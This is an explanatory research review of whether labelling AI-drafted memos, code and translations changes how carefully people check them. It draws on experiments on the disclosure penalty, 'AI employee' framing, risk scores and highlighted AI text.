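The managers strongly wanted junior analysts to disclose their use of ChatGPT but hesitated to disclose their own. Once they knew that analysts were using it, they also expected the work faster. Even an analyst whose reputation did not suffer from disclosure could therefore get a shorter deadline next time.

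Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code and varied only whether they were told that another engineer had written it with AI. Those told that AI was used rated the engineer's competence 9% lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, who therefore have more reason to keep quiet about using AI. Çıtak (2025) reported in the trade press that the experiment was part of a wider study of why so few engineers at their company used an AI coding assistant installed on every machine.

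A label may also affect how much other people are willing to contribute. For *When AI Does the Work* (2026), Nikolova, Milanova and Wang showed 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands three slogans about drinking more water, credited either to a marketing professional or to AI software. Participants could then volunteer a slogan of their own. Smith (2026) reports on the paper in *AI attribution alone cuts discretionary effort by 13%*, which calls it a Brookings study.

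Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* reports that a baseline of 26% of participants offered a slogan. The share was 13% lower in relative terms among those who had seen slogans credited to AI, a difference of a little over three people in every hundred. This doesn't show that a manager will check a marked memo 13% less carefully, because the survey respondents were deciding whether to write something new and nobody asked them to find a mistake.

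### How much AI use goes undeclared

The evidence on how many people hide their AI use is weaker than the evidence on how declaring it harms them. Smith writes that 42% of employees use AI in secret, often to keep the credit for themselves, but names no survey. Readers therefore cannot tell who answered, or whether "in secret" meant hiding a chatbot from a manager every day or not mentioning it once. Even a good survey could undercount these employees, because people who hide AI use from their employer may also hide it from a researcher. A count of employees also does not show what share of documents were written with undeclared AI help.

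Asking the people who receive the work avoids some of this, but they often have to guess whether AI wrote it. In a survey that *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites, 38% of American desk workers said they had received AI-generated "workslop", meaning poor AI output that a colleague passes on for others to sort out. They estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. Recipients may blame AI for a colleague's own bad writing, and good AI writing will usually escape notice, as it did with the managers in the consulting experiment.

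Properly measuring the gap between actual and declared AI use requires independent records of both for the same documents. The Linux kernel's tags recorded declarations, but nobody had a separate record of which commits involved AI. An office could compare the two if its editor logged accepted AI suggestions. If the log showed AI text in 60 of 100 memos and only 20 memos carried a declaration, at least 40 memos would contain undeclared AI text, not counting any with AI text pasted from elsewhere.

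People give various reasons for not declaring AI use. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) quotes one respondent who would "probably be ashamed" to admit using the tools, and another who feared that others would discount their contribution to a piece of code. A third, however, would declare AI use because staying silent meant taking undeserved credit. One of LeeYouk's interviewees used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout and thought this too minor to mention. The same person worried that viewers who saw a label would assume AI had made the whole post.

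Some staff leave AI use undeclared for reasons that have little to do with fear, such as forgetting. Workers in one study cited in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* did not volunteer their AI use because they assumed clients could recognise it. In Yusuf and colleagues' survey of 777 researchers, one likely reason for not disclosing was that generative AI had become normal.

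In one small study, writers mostly pasted from a chatbot whether or not they had been warned that software would check for AI. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, tested whether such a warning changes how people write. Twenty-one participants wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work with a chatbot available. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submission, and nine did not. Tabach then scored how much of each piece matched the chatbot's replies word for word, where 1 means a straight copy. The average was 0.953 for the warned writers and 0.978 for the others.

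Tabach also showed pairs of the finished pieces to 251 judges and asked which one a human had written. They picked the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time. Over 1,999 comparisons, this looks very unlikely to be chance, but the calculation treats the comparisons as independent even though they all involve the same 41 documents. A few warned writers with a natural style could have produced the result. The writers were mostly Tabach's friends and contacts, faced no penalty for using AI, and had no opportunity to declare it. The experiment gives no reason to think that a warning alone makes people write more of the text themselves, and it cannot show whether a warning would make them more honest.

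### Whether the penalty makes voluntary labels unreliable

The first argument against voluntary labels is that writers may have an incentive not to use them. Suppose that declaring AI use lowers the manager's trust in the analyst by 10 points, and that being found out lowers it by 25. These numbers are invented, but exposure did reduce trust more than disclosure in the Arizona experiments. With these numbers, the analyst loses less trust on average by staying silent unless the chance of being found out is above 40%. If most managers are like the consulting managers who could not pick out the ChatGPT version, the chance is probably well below that.

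The calculation leaves out conscience, office rules and the possibility that the manager will be pleased. None of these experiments varied the size of the penalty and then counted declarations, so the evidence that the penalty discourages declaration comes from what people say about their motives. Removing the penalty would probably not be enough, since many kernel contributors who left out the tag had never heard of it.

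Voluntary labels can be unreliable whatever the reason for silence. Let *u* be the share of memos that contain AI text and *d* the share of those whose writers declare it. If nobody declares AI use falsely, the share of unmarked memos that contain AI text is

*u*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ud*)

The table gives the result for some invented values.

| Memos that contain AI text | Unmarked memos with AI text if a third of writers declare | If 90% declare |
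|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 4% |
| 60% | 50% | 13% |
| 90% | 86% | 47% |

In an office where AI use is rare and nearly everyone declares it, a manager can reasonably assume that a person wrote an unmarked memo. Where staff use AI for 90% of memos, almost half of the unmarked ones contain AI text even if staff declare it nine times in ten. As AI use spreads, an office needs steadily better compliance for a missing label to remain good evidence of human writing.

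The presence of a label is more reliable than its absence, because few people have a reason to claim AI help they did not have. A manager who relies on labels can still check the wrong memo. If conscientious analysts both declare AI use and check what the model wrote, the marked memos may contain fewer errors than the unmarked AI ones. Schilke and Reimann describe a related unfairness, in which people who obey a disclosure rule are penalized while others are not. They recommend robust enforcement of any mandate. A manager can still learn something from voluntary labels about the memos that carry them, but the labels are a poor basis for finding every text that a faulty model produced.

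### Whether routine or automatic marking removes the stigma

If people distrust AI use because it seems unusual, an institution could try to make it ordinary. The best evidence for this is from Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues' *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026). In late 2025, they asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review four pieces of code each. Of these engineers, 97.8% used AI to generate code at least occasionally. The researchers randomly assigned each piece of code a sentence stating that AI had or had not assisted with it.

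The engineers did not rate authors who had used AI as noticeably less competent (*d* = −0.07, not distinguishable from zero), and the data ruled out a penalty as large as the one in the earlier experiment with engineers. They did take some information about the author into account, since they gave the same code lower marks when its author was a junior engineer.

Butler and colleagues also report that in that earlier experiment, at a large Chinese technology company, the overall penalty of *d* = −0.31 came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Their penalty was −0.46, against −0.02 among adopters. With adoption at 41%, the weighted average of the two is about −0.28, close to the overall figure. With Microsoft's adoption rate of 97.8%, the same calculation gives −0.03, which is consistent with the study there finding almost no penalty.

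A less encouraging explanation is that some engineers never noticed the sentence about AI. Butler and colleagues did not ask whether they had. Among reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the sentence said the author had used it, compared with 7 of 236 when it said the author had not. Some engineers clearly read the sentence, but nobody knows how many.

Evidence from other kinds of work points the other way. In the Arizona experiments, even people who knew AI well and used it often had less trust in those who disclosed using it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found that readers rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped, and that several attempts to reduce the penalty failed. Perhaps programmers care mainly whether code works, while readers of a story or a dismissal letter care whether a person meant it. A budget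 memo is probably closer to code in this respect, but none of these studies tested one.

A different remedy is to have software add the mark, which takes the decision away from the analyst and should make marking more complete even if the stigma stays the same. It probably won't reduce the stigma, because the Arizona researchers found a penalty even when disclosure was mandatory. Butler and colleagues note that Claude Code and other agents now add a standard co-author line to commits by default, and that reviewers may react to it differently from the plain sentence in their experiment. An analyst who still expects to be penalized for the mark can also avoid it by using a chatbot outside the editor and retyping the answer.

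An office could instead put a statement on every document, including those written without AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes research on the "Replicant Effect", in which readers distrust AI text when they believe that only some of what they are reading is AI-generated. The statements might therefore help if every memo had an AI-written part, but the contrast would remain if half of the statements said "no AI". In the Chinese experiment, engineers judged code presented as written either with or without AI, and the penalty still appeared.

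Schilke and Reimann suggest presenting AI use as a normal part of the job when introducing a disclosure rule. They expect that once AI use seems typical, disclosing it will be less likely to make people question the author's effort and sincerity. This would make it easier for the analyst to be honest, but the manager might also start to ignore the mark. At Microsoft, the sentence about AI had no detectable effect on how many comments reviewers left on the code.

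## Whether reviewers check labelled work more carefully

A manager who trusts a labelled memo less may still miss the same mistakes. The manager might call the fuel supplier and discover that a forecast in the memo is wrong, but might instead query half the memo on instinct, or feel uneasy and sign it anyway. Trust ratings don't distinguish between these responses. Researchers can do so only by planting errors in a document, varying what reviewers believe about its author, and counting the errors they catch.

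### Suspicion and discrimination

Suppose a batch of the transport department's memos makes 100 factual claims, 20 of them wrong. A manager who sees no label queries 18 claims, 10 of which are wrong. The table uses invented numbers to compare this manager with two who see a label. One has become more suspicious of every claim, while the other has become better at telling wrong claims from correct ones.

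| Manager | Wrong claims queried (of 20) | Correct claims queried (of 80) | Recall | Precision | F1 | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 10 | 8 | 50% | 56% | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Label, more suspicious | 14 | 18 | 70% | 44% | 0.54 | 1.28 |
| Label, better at discriminating | 14 | 8 | 70% | 64% | 0.67 | 1.81 |

Recall is the share of wrong claims that the manager queries, and precision is the share of queries that turn out to be justified. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

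F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The suspicious manager finds four more errors than the manager who sees no label, so the label would appear to work if only errors found were counted. But the suspicious manager also queries ten more correct claims, so precision drops and F1 hardly changes.

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as finding tumours on X-rays. It is

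*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the same as recall, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims that the manager queries. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. A higher *d*′ means the manager is better at telling wrong claims from correct ones. The first two rows both have a *d*′ of 1.28, because the suspicious manager is more willing to query a claim but no better at telling whether it is wrong.

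Extra suspicion can still be worthwhile. Here the manager catches four more errors but raises ten more needless queries, which is a net benefit if a wrong figure in a board paper harms the department more than two and a half needless queries do. But a manager with only half an hour spends part of it on those queries and may not reach the last few memos.

An "AI drafted this" label seems more likely to make the manager suspicious than to help the manager tell sound work from unsound, because it applies equally to the correct spending summary and the doubtful fuel forecast. It could help indirectly if it led the manager to look things up or search for mistakes typical of language models, such as invented references.

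### The same drafts from a tool, an "AI employee" and a person

Wiles and colleagues tested this on documents much like the department's memo. About a week after their survey, 857 of the 1,261 managers came back for an experiment, and 813 remained after the researchers dropped those who failed an attention check. Finance managers received five budget documents and human resources managers received five job descriptions, all with planted errors. The managers had 20 minutes to highlight, flag and comment on as many documents as they could.

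Managers in the same field all received the same documents, and only the account of who had drafted them differed. A randomly chosen third read that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool they had recently started using. Another third read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that had reported to them for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The rest read the same about Alex, a human employee.

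The table gives the results for all managers and for those whose organisations list AI agents on their charts. The figures for ALEX-3 and Alex are the AI-tool average plus the researchers' estimated effect. Precision, recall and F1 cover the 713 managers who submitted reviewed documents.

| Measure | All: AI tool | All: "AI employee" | All: human | Chart firms: AI tool | Chart firms: "AI employee" |
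|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Recall | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Asked for a further review when it could cost them | 46% | 48% | 45% | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59% | 58% | 56% | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 14% | 17% | 0% | 19% | 27% |

Across all managers, what they were told about who wrote the drafts made no detectable difference to how well they checked them. They missed nearly six in ten errors in each case.

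The comparison between the AI tool and the human employee is the most relevant to an ordinary disclosure label. F1 was 0.481 for the tool and 0.480 for the human. The published standard error of 0.018 gives a 90% confidence interval for the difference of about -3 to +3 points on a 100-point scale, so a much larger effect is unlikely. Recall and precision were also nearly equal, so the similar F1 scores do not mask a rise in suspicion like the one in the invented example.

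This is good evidence that reviewers don't automatically read AI drafts more closely than human ones, but about a quarter of the managers in the tool and human groups could not correctly report afterwards who had drafted the documents. If the description could affect only those who took it in, its effect on them could be about a third larger than the interval suggests. The experiment also had no group that was told nothing about the author, so it compares two attributions rather than a label with no label.

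The descriptions differed in the manager's role as well as in who wrote the drafts. Managers in the tool group were checking work they had supposedly produced themselves, while the others were supervising a subordinate. The transport manager is in neither position, because the analyst used the AI tool and the manager receives the result. A manager might check a colleague's AI-assisted memo differently from their own draft.

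The managers themselves believed that the source mattered. When asked whether knowing it had affected their reviews, those in the tool group gave an average of 3.7 out of 5. In the earlier survey, 59% of managers in firms without AI agents on their charts, and 66% in firms with them, said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly. Managers asked whether labels work would probably say that they do.

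### When the organisation already treats AI as staff

Managers whose firms list AI agents on their organisation charts did worse when they believed ALEX-3 had written the drafts than when they believed the AI tool had. Their F1 was about 7 points lower, a relative fall of 16%. In other firms, managers' F1 was 1.5 points higher with ALEX-3, a difference well within the range of chance.

Recall and precision were both lower with the "AI employee" than with the AI tool. If these managers had simply trusted ALEX-3 more, they would have flagged less of everything, and precision would have risen. For every 100 planted errors, the averages imply roughly 37 correct flags and 16 mistaken ones with the AI tool, compared with 30 correct and 18 mistaken with the "AI employee". The managers seem to have become worse at telling errors from correct text, which could happen if they read less attentively.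 The estimate for precision is less certain than the one for recall.

If chart firms were as common in the experiment as in the survey, each F1 figure for them is based on only about 55 managers. The error bars in the paper's charts show 90% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% ones. The effect of the "AI employee" description on F1 was 8.4 points worse in chart firms than elsewhere, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 15 points and a 95% interval of about 1 to 16. The description therefore probably does some harm in these firms, but we can't tell from this experiment whether the harm is trivial or serious.

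Subgroup findings are also more likely to be due to chance, because researchers can divide participants in many ways and one division may show a pattern by luck. Wiles and colleagues registered their outcomes in advance and had a reason to expect this split, because a job title for software should mean more where the organisation has made it official. They also divided managers by daily AI use, by whether they worked in the technology industry, and by company size, and none of these splits reproduced the pattern.

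However, managers were not randomly assigned to firms with AI agents on their charts. These firms are more often large, and their managers in the survey were more often in middle management than at the top. Listing an agent on the chart may change how managers check its work, or these firms may already differ in some other way that affects checking.

Managers in chart firms also asked for more help when the AI was described as an "AI employee". Almost everyone in the study requested a further review when doing so carried no risk, so the researchers added one. A manager who asked for a review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. On these terms, half of the chart-firm managers in the AI-tool group asked for a review. The share was 22 percentage points higher in the "AI employee" group.

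Asking for a second review may have been an attempt to pass the work on, but it was often sensible, because on average these managers had caught well under half of the errors. The "AI employee" description raised the share whose decision matched their actual performance by about 17 percentage points. A larger problem may arise if the second reviewer also assumes that somebody else is doing the checking. The department would then pay for two reviews and get little more checking than one would provide.

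### The shift in responsibility

After the task, managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leadership and anyone else. In chart firms, describing the drafter as an "AI employee" lowered the manager's own share by about 9 points and raised the AI system's share by about 8. The statistical support is weaker than for F1, because the gap between chart firms and other firms in the manager's own share was 9.8 points with a standard error of 5.2, so its 95% interval just includes zero.

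Managers responded differently to a human subordinate. Across the whole sample, the team received 12 more points with Alex than with the AI tool, while the manager's own share fell by only about 3, which could be chance. A team can retrain Alex, give him different work or withhold a bonus. Wiles and colleagues use "accountability wedge" for the gap that opens when people hold an AI system responsible but nobody can impose consequences on it. One manager they interviewed said of a mistake by the AI, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

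Wiles suggests an explanation in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. If you make a mistake in a spreadsheet, you normally blame yourself, but if you began calling the spreadsheet Steve, "at some point you might be convinced that Steve made a mistake". In the same way, Wiles suggests, managers check less because they feel that the work is no longer theirs. The results fit this explanation, since responsibility and accuracy moved in the same direction in the same group. But the researchers changed only the description of the drafter and did not separately tell some managers that they would be held responsible for the documents, so it is uncertain whether the loss of responsibility caused the weaker checking.

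Wiles proposes giving every AI agent a human owner who answers for its mistakes. In principle, that would close the gap between perceived and actual responsibility, but the experiment did not test whether it would also restore the missing seven points. In the meantime, as a simple precaution, an office that lists agents on its chart could write "AI tool" on its marks instead of the agent's name and job title.

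The figures above come from a March 2026 draft marked as preliminary. HCAMag reports that a July version, with the new subtitle *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, again showed a fall of about 16% in chart firms and little effect on most managers.

Some popular accounts make the result sound broader than it is. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of a magazine article by three of the paper's co-authors and a colleague, reports 18% fewer errors found but doesn't mention that the effect appeared only in a subgroup. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, correctly reports that differences in the full sample were insignificant, but also writes that managers inspected work most carefully when they thought a human had done it. In the March draft, that could describe chart firms, where F1 was 5 points higher for Alex than for the AI tool. Among all managers,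 F1 was 0.1 points higher for the AI tool.

### Code reviewers and the limits of a null result

Programmers often review a colleague's code by suggesting a specific replacement, which others can accept with one click. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) gave 385 participants a set of code changes that included one of these suggestions. They varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether a label attributed the suggestion to a human or an AI. Only some of the suggestions were correct.

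This design distinguishes reviewers who are more suspicious from those who are better at telling wrong suggestions from correct ones, because it separates over-compliance (accepting a wrong suggestion) from under-compliance (rejecting a correct one). A label that only made reviewers more suspicious would reduce over-compliance but increase under-compliance, while one that made them more discerning would reduce over-compliance without that increase.

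The labels had no statistically supported effect on reviewers' decisions, and there was no supported evidence that they mattered more for complex code. Reviewers did accept wrong suggestions more often when the code was more complex, which is also when a good label would be most useful.

It would be a mistake to conclude that labels make no difference at all. A result that is not statistically significant means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be compatible with a useful effect too. How large an effect they exclude depends mainly on the number of decisions. Suppose that each of the 385 participants judged one suggestion and that half of the suggestions were wrong. About 96 people under each label would then have had a chance to over-comply. If 40% of them did so, the standard error of the difference between the labels would be

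√(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 96) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. The labels would have to differ by about 14 points for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the AI label really reduced over-compliance from 40% to 30%, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about seven times in ten. Many institutions would be glad of such an improvement for the price of a line of text.

The 40% and the even split are assumptions, but they illustrate why the width of an interval matters more than whether a result is called "null". The average result from Wiles and colleagues excludes differences in F1 of more than about 3 or 4 points, at least for managers working under those conditions. The code-review result is harder to interpret because it lacks a similar interval. The same experiment did detect an effect of complexity, so labels probably matter less than complexity, though finding one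 effect significant and the other non-significant does not prove this.

Neither experiment had a group that saw no attribution, so comparing the labels could not show whether both made people more careful by reminding them that authorship mattered. Both experiments were also too short to show what happens after a reviewer has seen the same label several hundred times.

The participants were also managers and software reviewers, so the results may not carry over to a doctor signing dozens of drafted letters between appointments. They are even weaker evidence about how an AI system would act as the reviewer. An office can test an AI reviewer by submitting the same memo hundreds of times, changing only the author line, and comparing what the system flags. Because the system can be run without memory of earlier trials, this test could detect a much smaller effect than a study of a few hundred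 people could.

### Reviewers who say they are stricter

Other studies of programmers suggest that knowing the source does matter. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 students inspected and repaired code from a language model. Students who learned where the code came from put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures. This is the most encouraging result for labels, but the students were fixing the code themselves, whereas a manager who only has to approve a memo can do so without inspecting or repairing anything.

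Rahman and colleagues also describe a study by Huang and colleagues, who recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 37 students reviewing proposed code changes. Each change had a label naming a man, a woman or a machine as its author. The students accepted changes less often when the label named a machine, but the difference was small, and the machine was an automated repair tool that predated today's language models. A lower acceptance rate doesn't by itself show better review, because the students could have rejected good changes along with bad ones.

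Rahman and colleagues' own survey found much larger differences in what reviewers say they do. They asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests, which are code changes awaiting approval. Nearly 65% initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

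The respondents also said they would look for different evidence when reviewing AI-written changes. For these, 55% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be enough for approval, compared with 29% for human-written changes, and they placed less weight on test coverage. Unclear ownership would make 29% pause over AI-written code, about twice the share for human-written code. These are good reasons to mark AI work, since reviewers can't apply a different standard to it unless they know which work is AI-written.

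Still, the survey recorded intentions. It asked about both kinds of code in matched questions, which may have encouraged respondents to think their answers should differ. The managers who said they checked AI content more thoroughly may have been as sincere as the survey respondents, but in the experiment they caught the same share of errors in either case.

Reviewers' behaviour on real projects is also hard to interpret. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. They may have been more careful, or they may have needed the extra rounds because the code was worse or nobody could explain it. But Rahman and colleagues cite repository studies in which many changes submitted by AI agents received no human review, so there was no review for a label to improve.

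Labels may have opposing effects that roughly cancel out. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds a theory from practitioners' writing on the subject. In their view, polished AI code lowers a reviewer's attention, while scepticism towards AI makes review deeper, slower and more effective. If a label adds some scepticism when fluent writing has already made the reader less attentive, the average effect could be close to zero. That would fit the evidence, but the theory is built from opinions and needs to be tested with an experiment that varies polish and labelling separately.

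Over time, people may stop noticing the label. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends putting information about origin where the review takes place, but warns that a label does not check the work and may lose its effect where almost every change carries one. That may be one reason the Microsoft engineers showed no detectable response to the sentence about AI.

### Telling reviewers that a draft is unfinished

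A reviewer who learns that AI wrote a memo has to decide how to respond. Other cues leave the reviewer less to decide, and some have had larger effects than AI labels in experiments.

The software company Atlassian tested a label showing how finished a document was. It asked 903 office workers to evaluate a proposal for reducing requests to an IT support desk. The proposal had two basic flaws. It described a self-help website without a plan for getting staff to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by a fall in support requests.

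One group read a rough version of a document, and another read an AI-polished version. Readers of the polished version were 22% less likely to flag the first flaw, 15% less likely to flag the second, and 18% less willing to give feedback. They were also much more likely to think the author had worked hard and the document was nearly final. These are relative changes, so 22% could mean a fall from 50% to 39% or from 10% to about 8%.

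Readers of the polished version spent 62% more time on the review and found less. An office that measures careful checking by how long a manager keeps a document open could therefore be misled.

A third group read the polished version labelled "Status: Early Draft", with an explicit request for feedback. Willingness to criticise returned to its original level, and the share who thought the document was highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%. Readers still gave the author credit for effort. Atlassian concludes that the label "almost entirely negates" the effect of polish, but it gives no separate figure for how many flaws this group found, which is what matters most to the transport department. The label and the request were also introduced together, so either could explain most of the change.

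Atlassian, which produced the research, has a commercial interest in how teams work on documents, and it used a language model to classify the written answers. It also reports that polish did not meaningfully change how well managers detected flaws, so managers would have less need of such a label. The department still has reason for concern, because the managers in the budget and job-description experiment missed most of the planted errors.

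An "early draft" label would also be impractical, because the budget memo is supposed to be final by the time it reaches the manager. The label would be false, and managers would learn to ignore it if every finished memo carried one. The label "Nobody has checked the fuel forecast" would be true and would give the manager the same kind of reason to keep reading critically.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

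A direct instruction had one of the largest effects in this literature. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 participants, most of them experienced developers, to review code containing security weaknesses: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated method of encryption. Some received no special instructions. Others learned that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a short definition of one.

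That request made participants eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. They had the same code and knowledge as the other group. Many reviewers who miss such problems must therefore be able to find them but not be looking for them. Braz and colleagues cite a similar result for writing code. When other researchers asked students to build a system that stored passwords, none of those given the ordinary instructions stored them securely. Twelve of the students who were explicitly asked for a secure solution did at least something to protect the passwords.

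Two other groups in the review experiment also worked through a checklist, and the software warned them about items they had left unanswered. One checklist was based on a widely used security guide, and the other was a shorter list that the researchers had tailored to the code and its weaknesses. Neither significantly improved detection beyond the simple instruction. A tailored list is about as helpful as a checklist can be, so an office should not assume that adding a checklist to a clear request will help much.

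A reviewer instructed to concentrate on security may overlook a wrong calculation and may flag harmless lines as dangerous, and a count of vulnerabilities found does not measure either problem. The instruction also works only if someone knows what kind of error to expect. That is easy enough for the memo, where "Check each forecast against its source" specifies both the task and the sentences it applies to, unlike "AI was used in preparing this memo."

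None of these experiments compared an AI-origin mark with an instruction on the same document. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) examines reviews of AI-written code and leaves it to future research to establish which kinds of evidence improve them. The candidates include records of origin, test logs and notes on what a person adapted. An instruction and a mark could also work together, because a mark can show which memos need the instruction.

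### Telling reviewers where the risk is

Risk scores direct attention to the work most likely to contain a mistake, whoever or whatever produced it. Some of the information they use is itself provenance. Yu, Cogo and colleagues, in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, built Gherald, a tool that shows code reviewers how experienced an author is, how familiar the author is with the files involved, and how often those files have had bugs. Without this information, a reviewer might approve a ten-line fix because it is short, not realising that a newcomer has edited one of the project's most bug-prone files.

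In an experiment with 48 participants, those who had access to Gherald judged the riskiness of changes more accurately and found more of the known defects. They also tended to find defects faster, but that difference could have been due to chance. The sample was small, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to declare an improvement significant. Even so, the result suggests that background information helps reviewers when it has a known connection with errors. "This author has never edited this file" is therefore more useful for judging risk than "AI wrote this", unless the office has measured how often its AI drafts are wrong.

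Yu and colleagues first considered an existing program that predicts which changes will cause defects. On two large projects, only 49% and 30% of the changes it flagged were defective, and it missed more than 80% of the defective ones. They showed reviewers the underlying facts instead of a single verdict. An office that wanted to score its memos for risk would face the same difficulty, and would also need a record of past errors to do so.

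Meta has tested a risk score on a much larger scale, together with a change to the review process. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues used a language model to estimate how likely each code change was to cause a serious fault, then ran a five-week trial on 15,794 changes in the riskiest 5%. Half went through the normal process. For the other half, the system assigned an additional reviewer with relevant experience and warned the change's author if they tried to proceed without that reviewer's approval or another accepted way of resolving the risk. Authors could override the warning by giving a reason.

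Reviewers left 6% more comments on changes in the second group, and 9% more long comments. Authors revised their code more often and abandoned 13% more changes. The proportion of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold rose by almost 10%, while total time from submission to completion rose by less than half a percent.

These results are for a package of measures, so they do not show how much a risk score would achieve on its own. The additional reviewer could account for most of the new comments. The outcome measures are also indirect, as Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge. They did not count faults that reached users, and the final risk score came from the same model that had flagged the change. Authors could avoid the extra review by reworking their code until the score fell, which might make the code safer or might only make the model rate it as safer.

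## What happens when only some passages are marked

A passage-level mark works a little like a risk score by drawing attention to part of a document. Suppose the transport department highlights the three AI-drafted paragraphs of its budget memo in yellow and leaves the analyst's six plain. The manager can go straight to the AI-drafted fuel forecast. But if the manager has only half an hour, spending more of it on the yellow paragraphs leaves less time for the analyst's, which can also contain errors.

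A small eye-tracking study suggests that labels shift people's attention more than they increase it. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) showed portraits to 30 people, with some portraits labelled as made by AI or by a human. Participants glanced at the labelled faces more often but more briefly, and total viewing time did not increase.

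### What auditors found in highlighted AI text

The most direct evidence on highlighted AI text is still the 2023 study of InkSync, an editor that tracks each character a model wrote. Laban and colleagues asked 35 participants, mostly American office workers, to adapt sales emails for a fictional travel agency with a chatbot's help. The researchers chose destinations few participants would know well, such as Madagascar, and had the chatbot alternate between normal answers and answers with subtle factual errors.

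Each participant edited one email without help checking facts. For another, the editor warned them when a suggestion contained new information and offered search queries for checking it. Participants then had five minutes to audit an email from the earlier sessions that contained at least five accepted AI suggestions, some right and some wrong. They had to judge every passage that InkSync's audit view highlighted as AI text.

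Participants rejected 23% of the chatbot's wrong suggestions while editing without warnings, and 44% when they had warnings and search queries. When an audit followed as well, editors and auditors together caught 73%. Out of every 100 wrong suggestions, about 56 got past the editor despite the warnings, and the auditor caught roughly 30 of those.

A check took 44 seconds on average, and participants finished 80% of them in under a minute. At that speed, the transport manager could make about 40 checks in half an hour. However, the participants were checking facts they could usually settle with a search engine, such as whether a tourist attraction exists, and checking a figure for next year's fuel costs would take longer.

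Nobody in the study audited an email without highlights, so the results only compare auditing a highlighted email with not auditing it. A second reader given five minutes and an unmarked copy might have caught many of the same errors. The auditors also had good reason to be suspicious, because they had just spent two sessions with an unreliable chatbot.

The study cannot show what happened to the plain text either, because the auditors were told to check only what the AI had written. Some of the human writing was probably wrong. In an earlier experiment with the same editor, Laban and colleagues found a major factual error in 14.8% of emails that people edited with a conversational assistant, but also in 6% of those edited without one. An auditor who looked only at highlighted text would have missed the errors people made on their own.

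Even in highlighted text, a reviewer can read an error without noticing it. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* is a 2026 study of beginners correcting AI-written video descriptions. One draft contained an instruction to turn a sheet of paper 45 degrees, although the video showed a 90-degree turn, and only one of 13 editors corrected the error.

### Experiments with highlighted errors

No later experiment seems to have highlighted AI-written passages for some reviewers but not for others. The closest experiments highlighted suspected errors instead.

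Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, asked 24 professional translators to correct machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. Half worked from English into Italian and half from English into Dutch. A quarter of the translators saw plain text. The others saw highlights on words likely to be wrong, chosen by one of two automatic methods or based on corrections by earlier translators. The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, such as swapped numbers and a missing negation.

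Translators with plain text fixed 44% of the planted errors, while those with highlights fixed 60% to 63%. Highlighting more of the errors did not lead to more corrections. One automatic method highlighted every planted error and the other only 62%, yet translators fixed 60% with either. Each of these figures comes from just six people.

The two language groups treated the unhighlighted text in opposite ways. In the social media posts, Dutch translators who saw highlights from one of the automatic methods changed 8% of the characters it left unhighlighted, while those who saw no highlights changed 17% of the same characters. For the Italian translators, the figures were 18% with highlights and 6% without. The Dutch result is consistent with translators assuming that unhighlighted text was safe. The Italian translators may have taken the highlights as a sign that the whole translation needed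 work.

Each of these groups had only three translators, so personal habits could explain either result. Fewer edits don't necessarily mean more mistakes. When other professionals graded a sample of the Dutch translations, they found an average of 24 major errors in those edited without highlights, and between 18 and 32 in those edited with highlights.

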